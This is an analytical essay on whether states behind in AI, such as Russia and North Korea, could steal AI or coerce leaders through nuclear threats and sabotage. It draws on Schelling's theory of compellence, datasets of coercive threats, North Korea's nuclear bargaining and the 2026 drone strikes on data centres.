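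The evidence that AI helps with the break-ins themselves is weaker. Nick Carlsen of TRM Labs infers from TraderTraitor's new techniques that the group makes ample use of AI, and Park Seong-su of the security company Zscaler says that AI has made such operations much faster and less dependent on skill. Both know the field, but their companies sell protection against these thefts. Binance said that the attackers had compromised its internal AI tools, which shows that a company's own AI can be a way in, but not that the attackers used AI to get there. The laundering was clearly automated, but Elliptic rejected speculation that AI agents were running it and saw no sign of one making decisions, as The Block's *Elliptic says Binance hackers swapped stolen tokens for $124M in bitcoin* (2026) reports.

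The size of the thefts also does not show whether AI is behind them. Chainalysis found that the average loss per North Korean attack rose from about $51 million in 2021 to $186 million in 2026. If its total for 2026 is close to TRM's, that average implies about 40 attacks. Without the Binance theft, the average would fall to about $27 million, roughly half the 2021 figure. A single theft that large could be the work of AI, or of a dozen very good hackers who spent months on it.

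AI would be very profitable for hackers even if it increased their thefts only slightly. If a hacking unit that steals $2 billion a year spent $10 million on servers and stole 10% more as a result, it would gain $200 million, 20 times what it spent. It could run open models on its own machines, as Kimsuky reportedly does. However, exchanges can also use AI to find their own weaknesses, and few targets are as rich as Binance. The regime would also face the same shortage of sellers when it tried to buy more chips, so most of the extra money would probably go to the missile programme.

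## What military threats can obtain

Stolen money can buy AI only if somebody will sell it, and the owners of the best models will not sell to Russia or North Korea. A state with nuclear weapons can try to change their minds by threatening harm. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the first chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Thomas Schelling distinguished between taking something by force and making its owner give it up. A thief can copy a model's weights and the company may never find out, but a state that threatens war to get them needs someone in Washington or Beijing to decide to hand them over. Such coercion can work only if the victim would escape the harm by giving in.

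### Deterrence and compellence

The book's next chapter, Schelling's *The Art of Commitment*, divides coercive threats by their purpose. Deterrence is a threat meant to keep someone from starting something. Schelling settled on "compellence" for a threat meant to make someone act, because English had no convenient word for it.

A state trying to deter another can prepare and wait. If it lays a minefield, the invader decides whether anything explodes. Compelling another state to act is different because the state making the threat has to move first, and often has to keep hurting the other side until it gives way. Schelling illustrates this with a car parked across a road. A driver who wants to get past can always choose not to crash, so to make the parked car move by threatening to ram it, he has to drive so fast that he could no longer stop in time.

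Compellence also needs a deadline, because otherwise the victim can keep putting off complying. The victim must know how much is enough, which is clear when the demand is "stop where you are" but not when it is "cooperate". The hardest part is convincing the victim that giving in will settle the matter. An army that stays behind a line can see each day that the promise to leave it in peace is being kept, but an army that retreats a mile can't know whether it will be told to retreat another.

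*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser, 2011) lists further reasons why scholars expect compellence to be harder than deterrence. A government that gives in is publicly humiliated and may face more demands. It also loses something it already has, which people tend to mind more than missing out on a gain.

### Four demands on a leader

A nuclear-armed state that is behind in AI could make any of four demands.

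| Demand | Kind of threat | What the leader must do | How the threatener could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not use your AI against us | Deterrence | Hold back | It would notice an open attack, but perhaps not spying |
| Stop building | Mostly compellence | Halt training and keep it halted | Inspectors or spies |
| Share the technology | Compellence | Hand over models or chips, repeatedly | Test the models and count the chips |
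| Pay us | Compellence | Send money or goods | Count them |

Military threats can most easily obtain a narrow limit on how a rival uses AI. Russia already deters the United States from attacking its cities and missile silos, and whether AI planned the attack makes little difference to that threat. A threat against a broader range of uses would be much weaker, because American agencies could use AI to find flaws in Russian software or sort satellite photographs, and no single operation would justify a war. Schelling compares this kind of erosion to a child who has been told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then wades, and soon his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

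A demand to stop building frontier models would not be pure deterrence, because American and Chinese companies are already training them. Schelling observed that making someone stop an activity already under way is much like compellence. The threatening state would have to specify how much AI development it would accept. It could set a limit on the computing used for one training run, but Moscow, for example, could not easily check whether a company in Texas had complied. It would also have to maintain the threat for years to keep the halt in place.

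A state that wants to stop AI development therefore has a reason to issue warnings early. When Sechser compiled his list of compellent threats, he left out China's 1950 warning that American troops should not cross into North Korea, because they had not yet crossed. By the same rule, a warning against a training run that has not started would count as deterrence. Early warnings can still fail. In 1950 the Americans crossed anyway, and China entered the war. Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a proposed condition in which rivals would sabotage any bid for AI dominance, also depends on warning before the bid succeeds.

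A state that uses threats to make the leading state share its technology faces a different difficulty, because destroying a data centre would not give it the weights stored there. Schelling illustrates this kind of problem with a film scene in which a pirate holds a knife to a captive's throat to make him say where money is hidden, until the mate points out that a dead man can't tell. The state could threaten other things the leading state values, such as its cities, but that threat would be far larger than the demand.

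A leading state could hand over one model in an afternoon, but the state threatening it would soon need the next model, and would need chips throughout. Schelling thought that compliance over time requires a pledge, a hostage or a threat that can be repeated. Complying would also strengthen the state making the threat, which would be particularly bad if, for example, North Korea received a model that excels at hacking.

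Money is easier to obtain because it can be paid quickly, in any amount, and without giving away any of the leader's technology. The leader could easily afford as much as North Korean hackers steal in an ordinary year. Its main objection would be that paying might lead others to make threats too.

The four demands therefore do not get steadily harder in the order of the table. Holding back is the easiest to obtain, and payment probably comes next. Sharing is harder, and stopping is likely to be hardest, because the leader would give up its lead with no assurance that the other leader had stopped too. A leader that already wanted to slow down might agree readily, but then the threat would have had little effect.

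### Making the threat believable

Nuclear states plainly can't extort almost anything they want by threatening war. An American president who thought a nuclear war would be ten thousand times as bad as handing over a model would have reason to hand it over if refusing carried a risk of war greater than one in ten thousand. But the president would expect that risk to be close to zero, because the threatener would have to choose to start a war that destroyed its own country too.

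Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017), in *Standoffs*, a chapter of their book on nuclear coercion, add that nuclear weapons are a poor means of seizing things because they tend to destroy what is in dispute. Using them would also provoke sanctions and drive other countries into alliances against the attacker. A state fighting for its survival might accept those consequences, but states making compellent demands seldom have so much at stake. Failing to obtain a language model would hardly threaten Russia's survival, but Moscow might see its survival at stake if it thought the leading state's AI was about to make Russia's nuclear forces useless.

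Schelling's answer to the problem of credibility was a threat that leaves something to chance. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) retell his example of two climbers roped together in *Out of the Loop*. Neither climber would believe the other's threat to jump. But if one moves towards the edge, both might fall by accident, so the other may give in to make him come back. A state can create a similar risk by putting nuclear forces on alert or moving warheads near a border, because a mistake or a frightened officer could then start a war that no government had chosen.

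A state that makes a threat shares the risk it creates, so it has to care more about the outcome than its opponent does, or at least seem to. It must also be able to bear the risky steps for as long as the pressure takes to work. Threats of sabotage below the nuclear level are easier to believe because the state would lose less by carrying them out, but the sabotage would also do less harm to the opponent.

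A government could go further and let a machine decide whether to launch. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, tested whether this would make threats more effective. They asked people in the United Kingdom to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against its troops. Some respondents read that Vladimir Putin would decide whether to launch, and others that a computer would decide automatically.

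In the first experiment, with 800 members of the public, those who read about the automated system thought Russian nuclear use was about 12 percentage points more likely if NATO crossed the line than did those who read that Putin would decide. They were also more likely to strongly oppose crossing it (20% compared with 10.9%). In a second experiment, with about 1,060 people and less stark wording, participants again found the automated threat more believable, but its effect on willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

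The third experiment presented both versions to 117 British Members of Parliament. They were about nine points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated, but they put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39% in both cases. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates for the automated threat, or may have thought it gave them a better excuse to back down.

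Between 42% and 47% of respondents in the first experiment still supported defying Russia, whichever threat they read. The experiments also made the threats easy to believe, because respondents learned that intelligence agencies had confirmed the order and, in the automated version, that the system was on. A real government would have to convince its enemies of both points.

Automation could also make a threat more believable when it is meant to deter an attack, but it could hardly enforce a demand for technology. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, Dead Hand, that used seismic, radiation and pressure sensors to look for a nuclear attack and could pass launch authority to an officer in a bunker. Russia would not need frontier AI to build something similar today. But no sensor can detect that a company has begun to train a forbidden model or failed to hand over its newest one.

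### How often threats have worked

Sechser's dataset covers 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which one state demanded a material change from another and backed the demand with a threat of force. The targets complied in full in 87 of them, or 41.4%. Territory was at issue in 123 episodes. Only 15 involved demands for reparations, meaning money or other compensation, and the dataset has no category for technology. Threats accompanied by a show of force, such as moving troops, succeeded half the time, compared with 12.5% for those that weren't. Part of that difference is probably because governments that intend to carry out their threats are more likely to move troops.

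The overall rate is a poor guide to what Russia or North Korea could get from the United States, because the target was a minor power in 85% of the 242 pairs of threatener and target.

Sechser and Fuhrmann used the same dataset to test whether nuclear weapons make threats more effective. They applied a stricter standard, counting a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the threatener did not have to use force. Nuclear states succeeded 20% of the time and other states 32%. Adjusting for factors such as the balance of conventional forces and what was at stake gave estimates of 29% and 41%, but the difference was too uncertain to show that nuclear weapons make threats less effective.

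Sechser and Fuhrmann found that nuclear states' demands were easier than other states' in one respect. About half concerned territory or leadership, which governments guard most fiercely, compared with 72% of other states' demands. This is evidence against the idea that nuclear states fail because they make harder demands. Some of their failures also involved demands that seem easy. In 1968 the United States could not make North Korea, which had no nuclear weapons, return the captured spy ship *Pueblo*. North Korea freed the crew eleven months later, after an American apology, and kept the ship.

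The data include only 49 threats by nuclear states, so a small advantage could have gone undetected. But nuclear weapons clearly do not give their owners a general power to extort, despite their destructiveness.

The political scientist Matthew Kroenig reached a more favourable conclusion in 2013. He studied 52 pairs of opponents in 20 crises where both sides had nuclear weapons and found that the state with the larger arsenal was more likely to prevail, according to *Compelling with the Bomb* (Downes and Glaser, 2024). He reasons that this state would suffer less in a nuclear war and can therefore run greater risks.

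The two sides disagree largely because they count different things. By Sechser and Fuhrmann's account, about 85% of the entries in the database Kroenig used contain no coercive threat. In 1964, for example, American aircraft helped to rescue hostages in the Congo while the Soviet Union only protested. The database records an American victory and a Soviet defeat, although neither threatened the other. It also counts wars that a state won after its threat failed, such as the expulsion of Iraq from Kuwait in 1991. Kroenig would reply that nuclear weapons influence every crisis between nuclear states, whether or not anyone mentions them. That is reasonable, but it means his result concerns winning crises in general rather than getting another state to hand something over.

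Even if Kroenig is right, his finding would help these two states very little against the United States. North Korea has far fewer warheads, and Russia has no meaningful superiority. China is the only AI leader with clearly fewer warheads than Russia, and Russia borrows Chinese models and hopes to buy Chinese chips.

Downes and Glaser object to both sides' statistics because few of the cases involve a nuclear threat at all. By their definition, such a threat appears in 12% of Sechser and Fuhrmann's cases with a nuclear threatener and 17% of Kroenig's. They searched for every compellent demand since 1945 that a state had backed with a nuclear threat, spoken or implied, and found ten. Three plausibly succeeded:

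- Japan surrendered in 1945 after the United States had used atomic bombs and threatened to drop more.
- The Soviet Union removed its missiles from Cuba in 1962, although the United States also made concessions.
- China returned to border talks in 1969, after Soviet diplomats had asked other governments how they would react to a strike on Chinese nuclear sites.

Ten cases are too few to read much into a 30% rate, and Downes and Glaser are more interested in when threats work. If both sides can see a nuclear threat coming, states with weak commitment back out early. Those that remain are about equally committed, so the size of their arsenals doesn't predict which will yield. If the threat is a surprise, the target has to consider the other side's arsenal for the first time and is more likely to yield when its own is much weaker.

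A sudden nuclear ultimatum over AI would probably surprise the United States, but unlike Japan in 1945, the United States could retaliate with nuclear weapons. China is a closer match for the 1969 case, but the Soviet Union gained only a return to talks, a result Sechser and Fuhrmann dismissed as "feeble". China also has far more means of retaliation now than it had then. None of the ten threats demanded technology or money.

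### What North Korea was paid for

North Korea has done better by offering to stop its weapons programme. In March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it had promised not to build nuclear weapons. A year later one of its negotiators warned that war would turn Seoul into a sea of fire. In May 1994 it began removing about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor at Yongbyon. The rods held enough plutonium for perhaps five or six bombs. The Clinton administration considered bombing the site. American commanders thought a war could cause hundreds of thousands of South Korean military casualties in its first three months.

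Former president Jimmy Carter went to Pyongyang in June, and in October the two governments signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea would freeze its reactors and let inspectors watch them. In return it would get 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year and, by a target date of 2003, two modern power reactors less suited to making bombs. It received most of the oil, though often late. An international consortium spent about $1.5 billion on the reactors but never finished them.

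The agreement collapsed after the United States accused North Korea in 2002 of secretly enriching uranium. Oil deliveries stopped, North Korea expelled the inspectors and extracted the plutonium from the fuel rods, and in 2006 it tested a bomb. In 2007 it obtained a second agreement, which promised up to a million tonnes of oil or its equivalent in other aid for disabling Yongbyon. That agreement broke down within two years.

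North Korea, a poor country of some 20 million people, brought the most powerful state in the world to the edge of war and obtained fuel, food and the promise of reactors. This could easily be called successful blackmail. The US Congressional Research Service counted more than $1.3 billion in American aid between 1995 and 2008, slightly more than half of it food.

But the United States got something in return for its aid. North Korea's plutonium programme stopped for eight years, and the two larger reactors it had been building could have produced enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year. Much of the food came in response to a famine, which the United States would probably have helped to relieve anyway. On this reading, North Korea exchanged restraint for aid on terms that both sides accepted for a while.

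Threats still mattered to the sale. The artillery facing Seoul protected what North Korea had to sell by helping to deter the Americans from destroying Yongbyon. The fuel rods also stayed in the country, in storage that North Korea could reopen if the payments stopped. This gave it a threat it could repeat, which Schelling thought was necessary when demanding long-term payment. The threat worked for oil, which could arrive by the shipload, but the reactors were a technology transfer that would take years, and the political will to finish them ran out.

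North Korea's failures also show the limits of this method. In 2000 it asked for $1 billion a year to stop exporting missiles, and Washington refused. It has since tested far more powerful weapons, but none of those tests has brought in aid on the scale of the 1990s. Downes and Glaser classify its nuclear threats of 2013, 2016 and 2017 as deterrence. The United States had paid to keep North Korea from building a bomb, and once the bomb existed, payment could achieve much less.

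North Korea has no AI programme that a leading state would make concessions to freeze. It could offer to halt nuclear tests, missile exports or hacking in return for chips, but chips would require the kind of continuing technical supply that it never received under the Agreed Framework. Money would be easier to get, though its hackers now steal more in an ordinary year than the United States gave it in all of those fourteen years.

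### What Russia's threats slowed

Russia has a far larger arsenal, which it has used since February 2022 to try to limit Western help for Ukraine. When Ukrainian troops broke through in the Kharkiv and Kherson regions that autumn, Russian officials talked openly of nuclear strikes. William Burns, then head of the CIA, later said there had been a "genuine risk" that Russia would use smaller nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a report that American intelligence put the chance as high as 50% if Russia's lines in the south collapsed.

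Desyatnikov (2026), in *The Curtain Falls on Putin's Nuclear Theater*, argues that Russia's nuclear threats worked on the Biden administration, which sent weapons in small steps and restricted how Ukraine could use them. Real Clear Defense's *Escalation Without Detonation* (2026), an opinion piece by a researcher at a Washington think tank, makes the same case about long-range missiles. Ukraine received American ATACMS missiles in the autumn of 2023 but did not get permission to fire them into Russia until November 2024.

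Desyatnikov thinks the threats had lost their force by late 2025. In October Donald Trump imposed sanctions on Russia's oil companies. Putin then announced tests of a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo, and Trump ordered American nuclear testing to resume. The Kremlin hurriedly explained that it had only tested nuclear engines and had not exploded anything.

Both pieces are commentaries that urge a firmer American line, and neither separates fear of escalation from other causes of delay. Those causes included limited American stocks of some missiles and the need to train Ukrainian crews. Trump's delays before October also had much to do with his hopes for a peace agreement. Fear of escalation persisted that month, when he declined to send the Tomahawk cruise missiles Ukraine wanted and gave escalation as one of his reasons.

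The West may also have got around Russia's threats by sending Ukraine weapons gradually. It sent artillery rockets, then tanks, then longer-range missiles and fighter aircraft, much as the child in Schelling's example, told to stay out of the water, goes in a little at a time. Each delivery differed too little from the one before to be worth a nuclear war, and Russia ended up tolerating what it had warned against. If that is right, a Russian warning against larger AI models could fail in the same way, because companies also build them in steps, each only somewhat more capable than the last.

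Russia's threats were more successful when it demanded less. Schwartz and Horowitz think the threats may have helped keep NATO from sending its own forces into the fighting. Most NATO governments would have stayed out anyway to avoid war with a nuclear power, so it is hard to know how much the threats added. Staying out required no change in policy, whereas stopping the supply of weapons would have meant publicly abandoning Ukraine. Russia did not get them to stop the supply even in the autumn of 2022, when American officials took the danger of nuclear use most seriously.

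## The argument that a laggard will threaten, premise by premise

Russia's threats over Ukraine concerned a war on its own border. Whether a state that is behind in AI would threaten a leader over AI is a newer question, and most people who write about it have China in mind. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that states would sabotage any rival project that came close to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. This is the argument behind mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), which they named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

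They wrote mainly about superpowers. They class small pariah states with terrorists as "rogue actors", whom the great powers should keep from getting AI chips. That fits North Korea better than Russia, but the reasoning could apply to either. For a nuclear-armed laggard it has four premises:

1. A large AI lead would let the leader disarm the laggard or dictate to it.
2. The laggard will see this coming and believe it.
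3. The laggard can threaten something that would stop the leader's project.
4. The leader will yield.

A laggard might act on the first premise even if it were false. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that a state would gain complete domination by winning the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match the best humans at every kind of thinking. They still list preventive war among the dangers of racing, because believing that the winner would dominate is enough to give states a reason to attack.

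### Disarming a nuclear state

Hendrycks and colleagues separate two degrees of superiority. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could overwhelm its rivals without disabling their nuclear weapons, for instance with a cyberattack that wrecked all their infrastructure at once. A "strategic monopoly" would make those weapons useless too, perhaps because the leader could find every missile submarine and mobile launcher, or build defences that could stop any retaliation. Superintelligence would also speed up all military research at once, so a rival would not know which invention to prepare for.

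Nobody can refute a claim about inventions that don't exist yet, but specialists can judge how hard the known routes are. On the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, named three ways to defeat a second-strike force, the nuclear weapons meant to survive an attack and be fired in reply. An attacker could destroy all the weapons in one blow, cut the links leaders use to order a launch, or shoot down the missiles in flight.

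Submarines are the hardest nuclear forces to destroy. Seawater blocks radar, and a modern submarine makes very little noise. The attacker must also find every one at the same moment, because a single surviving submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. AI could help the attacker by combining sonar with magnetic sensors and satellite images of faint wakes. The defender can respond by jamming the sensors or playing recorded submarine noise to create false targets.

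But Russia has some reason to worry. The US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines for a time between the 1960s and the 1980s, when they were noisier and had to pass through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open ocean. Winter-Levy says the Americans never came close to being able to destroy the whole force, but a similar period could come.

AI is better suited to finding missiles carried on lorries. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study. Software that narrowed down where a launcher might be would also reduce the number of warheads needed to cover the area. But Russia could hang netting over roads, build decoys, and move its launchers at night or under cloud, none of which requires advanced AI.

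Winter-Levy finds hacking the command network the hardest route to assess. An attacker cannot rehearse on the real network, because the other side might take the attempt for the start of a war. Even a successful hack might not prevent retaliation, because some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground and systems like Dead Hand are designed to allow retaliation when normal command fails.

Russia's position differs most from North Korea's on missile defence. Winter-Levy mentions American talk of spending around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might block North Korea's intercontinental missiles but could not block an arsenal the size of Russia's. If an AI-assisted attack destroyed 90% of either state's warheads, estimated stockpiles suggest Russia would have about 440 left and North Korea six. This calculation is too simple, since Russia keeps many warheads in storage and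 outsiders don't know how many of North Korea's would work on a missile. Still, the American system might stop six warheads but could not stop hundreds, and it would do nothing against North Korea's artillery facing Seoul.

Specialists disagree about whether an attacker would gain much by destroying 90% of an enemy's nuclear arsenal. Most academics think the remaining tenth would deter an attacker almost as well as the full arsenal, because no government would sacrifice several of its cities for victory. The US government has long considered losing two cities very different from losing twenty, and has planned to limit damage by destroying as many enemy weapons as it can. Moscow would have to judge the threat by the US government's view, so it could start to worry well before AI made a perfect first strike possible.

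Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that their reassurance depends on the laggard having time to adapt, and that there would be a dangerous period if AI improved the leader's military faster than that. A rival would notice an ocean filling up with sensors, but might not notice that American software had become much better at reading the pictures that satellites already take. An American president would still have to risk several cities on a system that nobody could test in advance. Lalwani doubts that a president would simply accept a claim that AI had located every Chinese warhead.

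Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, are less sure of the outcome but also point to the weapons' simplicity. A warhead is 1940s technology and has no network connection to hack. A state that feared AI could give more officers the authority to launch, or build a system that fires unless someone regularly cancels it. It could also hide a stockpile on its own territory and threaten to detonate it there. Missile defence could not prevent the detonation, which might cause a nuclear winter. Russia could take all of these steps without frontier AI, and North Korea could take the first two. These steps would also make an accidental nuclear war more likely.

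Even if the arsenals remain safe, the leader might be able to dictate to a laggard in lesser matters. Goldstein and Salib note that nuclear powers generally don't use or threaten nuclear weapons in proxy wars, so a state with far better AI could expect to win more of them. Russia could lose influence over its neighbours this way without being attacked itself. The leader would gain much less on the matters a nuclear state cares about most. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic strength, as Winter-Levy points out, but can hardly make it do anything it doesn't want to.

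The first premise is therefore weak if it means that falling behind would do a state enough harm to justify a nuclear threat, at least for Russia and as long as AI progress is gradual. It is much more plausible if it means that a laggard would lose allies and influence, but nuclear threats have a poor record of protecting those.

### Seeing the danger in time

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) think that national security officials will understand the danger because spying on a rival's technology is already their job. They also think that a rival's promises would not reassure these officials. Russia, for example, would not take comfort in an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

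A spy would need to know what to look for, though. Jason Ross Arnold's essay *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) points out that states can count chips and photograph data centres, but that progress may come from better algorithms, which they can't see. Senior American policymakers said they were surprised when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, although the United States had watched Chinese AI closely for years. Arnold says a state might miss a breakthrough, or might see a rival collecting chips for an ordinary cloud service and mistake this for a bid for dominance.

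A laggard is more likely to make either error. To judge whether a stolen training report describes a breakthrough or routine work, an intelligence service needs people who know how frontier models are built. Russia has some, and North Korea probably has very few. North Korea's IT workers might get hold of a company's files, but someone in Pyongyang would still have to recognise which documents mattered.

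Wildeford and Delaney object that AI development also has no clear red lines. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI advances in small steps, as the West's arms deliveries to Ukraine did, and no single step would obviously call for a response.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that there is at least one line, an "intelligence recursion," in which a large number of AI systems research and design their successors without people. They say most projections put superintelligence months to years after that point, which would leave time to act. They add that a vague line can also deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it must be, and no rival seems eager to test the threshold.

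The second point is stronger than the first. Companies hand research over to AI one task at a time, so there may be no single day when it starts to run without people. Vague threats have worked for the United States partly because everyone believes it would notice an attack on its power grid. Nobody would be as confident that Russia would notice when a laboratory in California automated the last part of its research.

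Russia's leaders have not been saying publicly that an American lead would be fatal. In 2017 Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world. At Sberbank's conference in November 2026 he recalled the remark and said the situation had changed dramatically. Pravda.ru reports that he now thinks having even the latest AI "no longer guarantees technological superiority", because a country also has to reorganise its economy and administration around it. He qualified his earlier claim more than he withdrew it, since he still spoke of a leading position that countries could win. Russia has no frontier model, so one would expect its president to make such a qualification.

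Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, was more ambivalent. In a September 2026 post about AI and the end of the world, he called fears of AI real but the prospect of human extinction hazy. Lenta.ru's *Медведев высказался о конце света* (2026) reports that he thought AI could do colossal damage, for example by destroying nuclear power stations. He thought countries should logically try to agree on how to use AI, but that corporations would not let them. He said people could only hope that AI would take pity on its parents. Medvedev often threatens nuclear war, but in the remarks Lenta.ru quotes he only joked about a disaster that Russia couldn't prevent.

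A government that planned to threaten the United States over AI would have good reason to first call a foreign lead a danger to its survival, as Moscow did for years about Ukraine joining NATO. Putin's speech did nearly the opposite. His generals may think differently in private, and a few striking American successes could change what Russia says publicly within months. But on the evidence of late 2026, Russia's leaders are talking more about their country's dependence on foreign software than about AI that could disarm it.

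North Korea would need less persuading that the United States is hostile, because it has built its defence on that assumption. It might have more trouble understanding how AI could make that hostility more dangerous.

### What a laggard could hit

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of possible attacks on an AI project. It starts with espionage, followed by covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers spoil a training run. Open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants come next, then physical attacks on data centres. The top rung is wider hostilities, including threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI. They think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary.

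Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that leading states can't easily protect themselves. Frontier training needs enormous buildings that give off a lot of heat. Putting them deep underground could make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and saboteurs could strike during the extra years of building.

In 2026 several states tested how vulnerable data centres are. In March, Iranian drones directly struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a drone that landed near a third, in Bahrain, damaged it, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). The strikes damaged the buildings and cut the power, and the water used to put out fires did further damage. But the disruption was local, because Amazon spreads its services over 39 regions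 and told customers to move to other regions.

The damage lasted longer than these first reports suggested. CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* reports that some customers lost data permanently. In July Iran claimed to have destroyed the Bahrain site with cruise missiles in retaliation for an American attack on a nuclear power project, according to Daily Pakistan's *Amazon Web Services' Cloud Infrastructure in Bahrain comes under Iranian Strikes* (2026). Bahrain had not responded to the claim at the time. In September Amazon said it could not restore its Bahrain facility or one of its data zones in the Emirates, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026). That fits Iran's claim but doesn't show which attack did the damage.

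Iran also made the kind of threat the MAIM argument is about. It threatened OpenAI's Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi and the regional offices of Nvidia, Microsoft, Apple, Google and 14 other American technology companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia bombs Ukrainian data centers in latest escalation*. Iran was at war with the United States and picked valuable American property within reach. It has no nuclear weapons and wasn't trying to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

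Ukraine's attacks on Russia came closer to hitting AI development. On 8 October a drone strike caused a fire at Yandex's data centre in Sasovo, a site south-east of Moscow with tens of thousands of servers. It housed two of the three supercomputers the company uses to develop its AI model, and Yandex said it could not confirm whether the equipment could be repaired, according to Cyprus Mail's *Russia’s Yandex says second data centre hit by drone attack* (2026). The next day drones completely disabled several modules of a newer Yandex site in the Kaluga region. That site has a capacity of 63 megawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia*.

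Ukraine may not have meant to hit the supercomputers. The Sasovo data centre is on the grounds of a machine-tool factory that supplies the defence industry, and Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack* notes that either the data centre or the factory could have been the target. Volodymyr Zelensky said afterwards that Russia had been hitting Ukrainian data centres and that Ukraine was responding in kind.

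Russia had been attacking data centres since September. A Russian drone struck one in central Kyiv and killed four people in the area. Moscow said Ukrainian military intelligence used the site. The strikes cut off the internet for about 100,000 households and led Ukraine to move some of its digital infrastructure underground. They show that Russia is willing to bomb data centres, but Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and was already at war with Russia.

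None of these campaigns is known to have ended an AI programme. Sberbank, which has its own machines, unveiled GigaChat 4 seven weeks after the Sasovo fire. Yandex was hurt more, because sanctions prevent it from buying new Nvidia processors. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers* predicts that Yandex would have to train future models on Chinese infrastructure if it lost the supercomputers.

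An American company whose data centre was attacked could order replacements and move the work to another site in the meantime, so the same attack would do more lasting harm to a laggard than to a leader. If Russia bombed an American data centre, the United States could reply by destroying much of Russia's remaining AI computing power.

Distance also protects the American sites. Iran and Ukraine hit targets within range of their drones, while the largest American data centres are thousands of kilometres from Russia. Russian bombers and submarines carry conventional cruise missiles that could reach parts of North America. However, Russia's Kh-101 missile has a nuclear version, the Kh-102, and American commanders could not be sure which one was approaching. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* describes the same danger with China's long-range missiles, which don't seem able to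 carry out a strike that the Americans would know was non-nuclear.

Russia would more likely start with hackers or hired saboteurs. Delaney lists cutting cables and damaging grid connections among the possible methods, and thinks states are more likely to use the milder methods. One reader responding to his essay put the chance of low-level Chinese sabotage at about 95% and of direct strikes at about 20%. But low-level sabotage may not be enough. Wildeford and Delaney point out that companies can rebuild data centres or move training elsewhere, and that spreading a training run over many sites would make it harder to disrupt.

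A nuclear explosion high above the United States is the one attack that would almost certainly stop American AI development for a long time. Its electromagnetic pulse could wreck the power grid and electronics over a huge area, including AI data centres. Delaney thinks this could set development back by years. Russia could do it, and North Korea might be able to with one warhead, but the United States would probably regard it as the start of a nuclear war.

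North Korea has a more precise target nearby. SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, make most of the high-bandwidth memory that advanced AI chips need, and several of their main plants are near Seoul, well within range of North Korean missiles. Hendrycks and Khoja think a powerful state could interrupt the supply of top AI hardware for months or even years. A threat to these plants would affect every American AI company, and North Korea could carry it out without firing a missile beyond the Korean peninsula. But doing so would mean war with South Korea and the United States, which North Korea built nuclear weapons to avoid.

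### Whether the leader would give way

Delaney's first reason for expecting the United States to yield is that it fears a major war. American voters don't care much about dominating the world with AI, but they would care a great deal about a nuclear crisis. A president could also slow AI down and cite American worries about safety, without admitting to having given in. And if both sides agreed to slow down, neither would lose its position relative to the other.

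The last of these reasons applies to China but hardly to Russia or North Korea. China could offer to restrain its own frontier projects in exchange for American restraint, while Russia has none to restrain. If the United States stopped in response to a Russian threat, China would take the lead unless it stopped too. An American president would therefore have to give up more to satisfy Russia than to satisfy China, and would get less in return.

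Wildeford and Delaney doubt that threats of sabotage are credible, even when China makes them. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and a missile strike on a data centre would be more dangerous than a cyberattack. The attacker would run this risk for an uncertain result. The United States could also commit in advance to massive retaliation, protect its data centres better and hide how far its AI had progressed. Yielding to a threat would look like submitting to blackmail, so it might be politically impossible even if it were wise.

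Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics wrongly judge MAIM by the standard of nuclear deterrence, which works by threatening retaliation after an attack. Sabotage would stop a dangerous project before it was finished, as the United States has tried to do with Iran's nuclear programme. It doesn't need the leader's consent, and it would work even if the leader never found out who was responsible. A state could also start with mild sabotage and increase it gradually, which would give the leader time to see that the state was serious.

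This answers the doubt about attribution but changes the argument. If Russia can disable an American project by itself, it doesn't matter whether the president yields, only whether Russia can do enough damage and keep doing it. In Schelling's terms, Russia would be using brute force rather than coercion.

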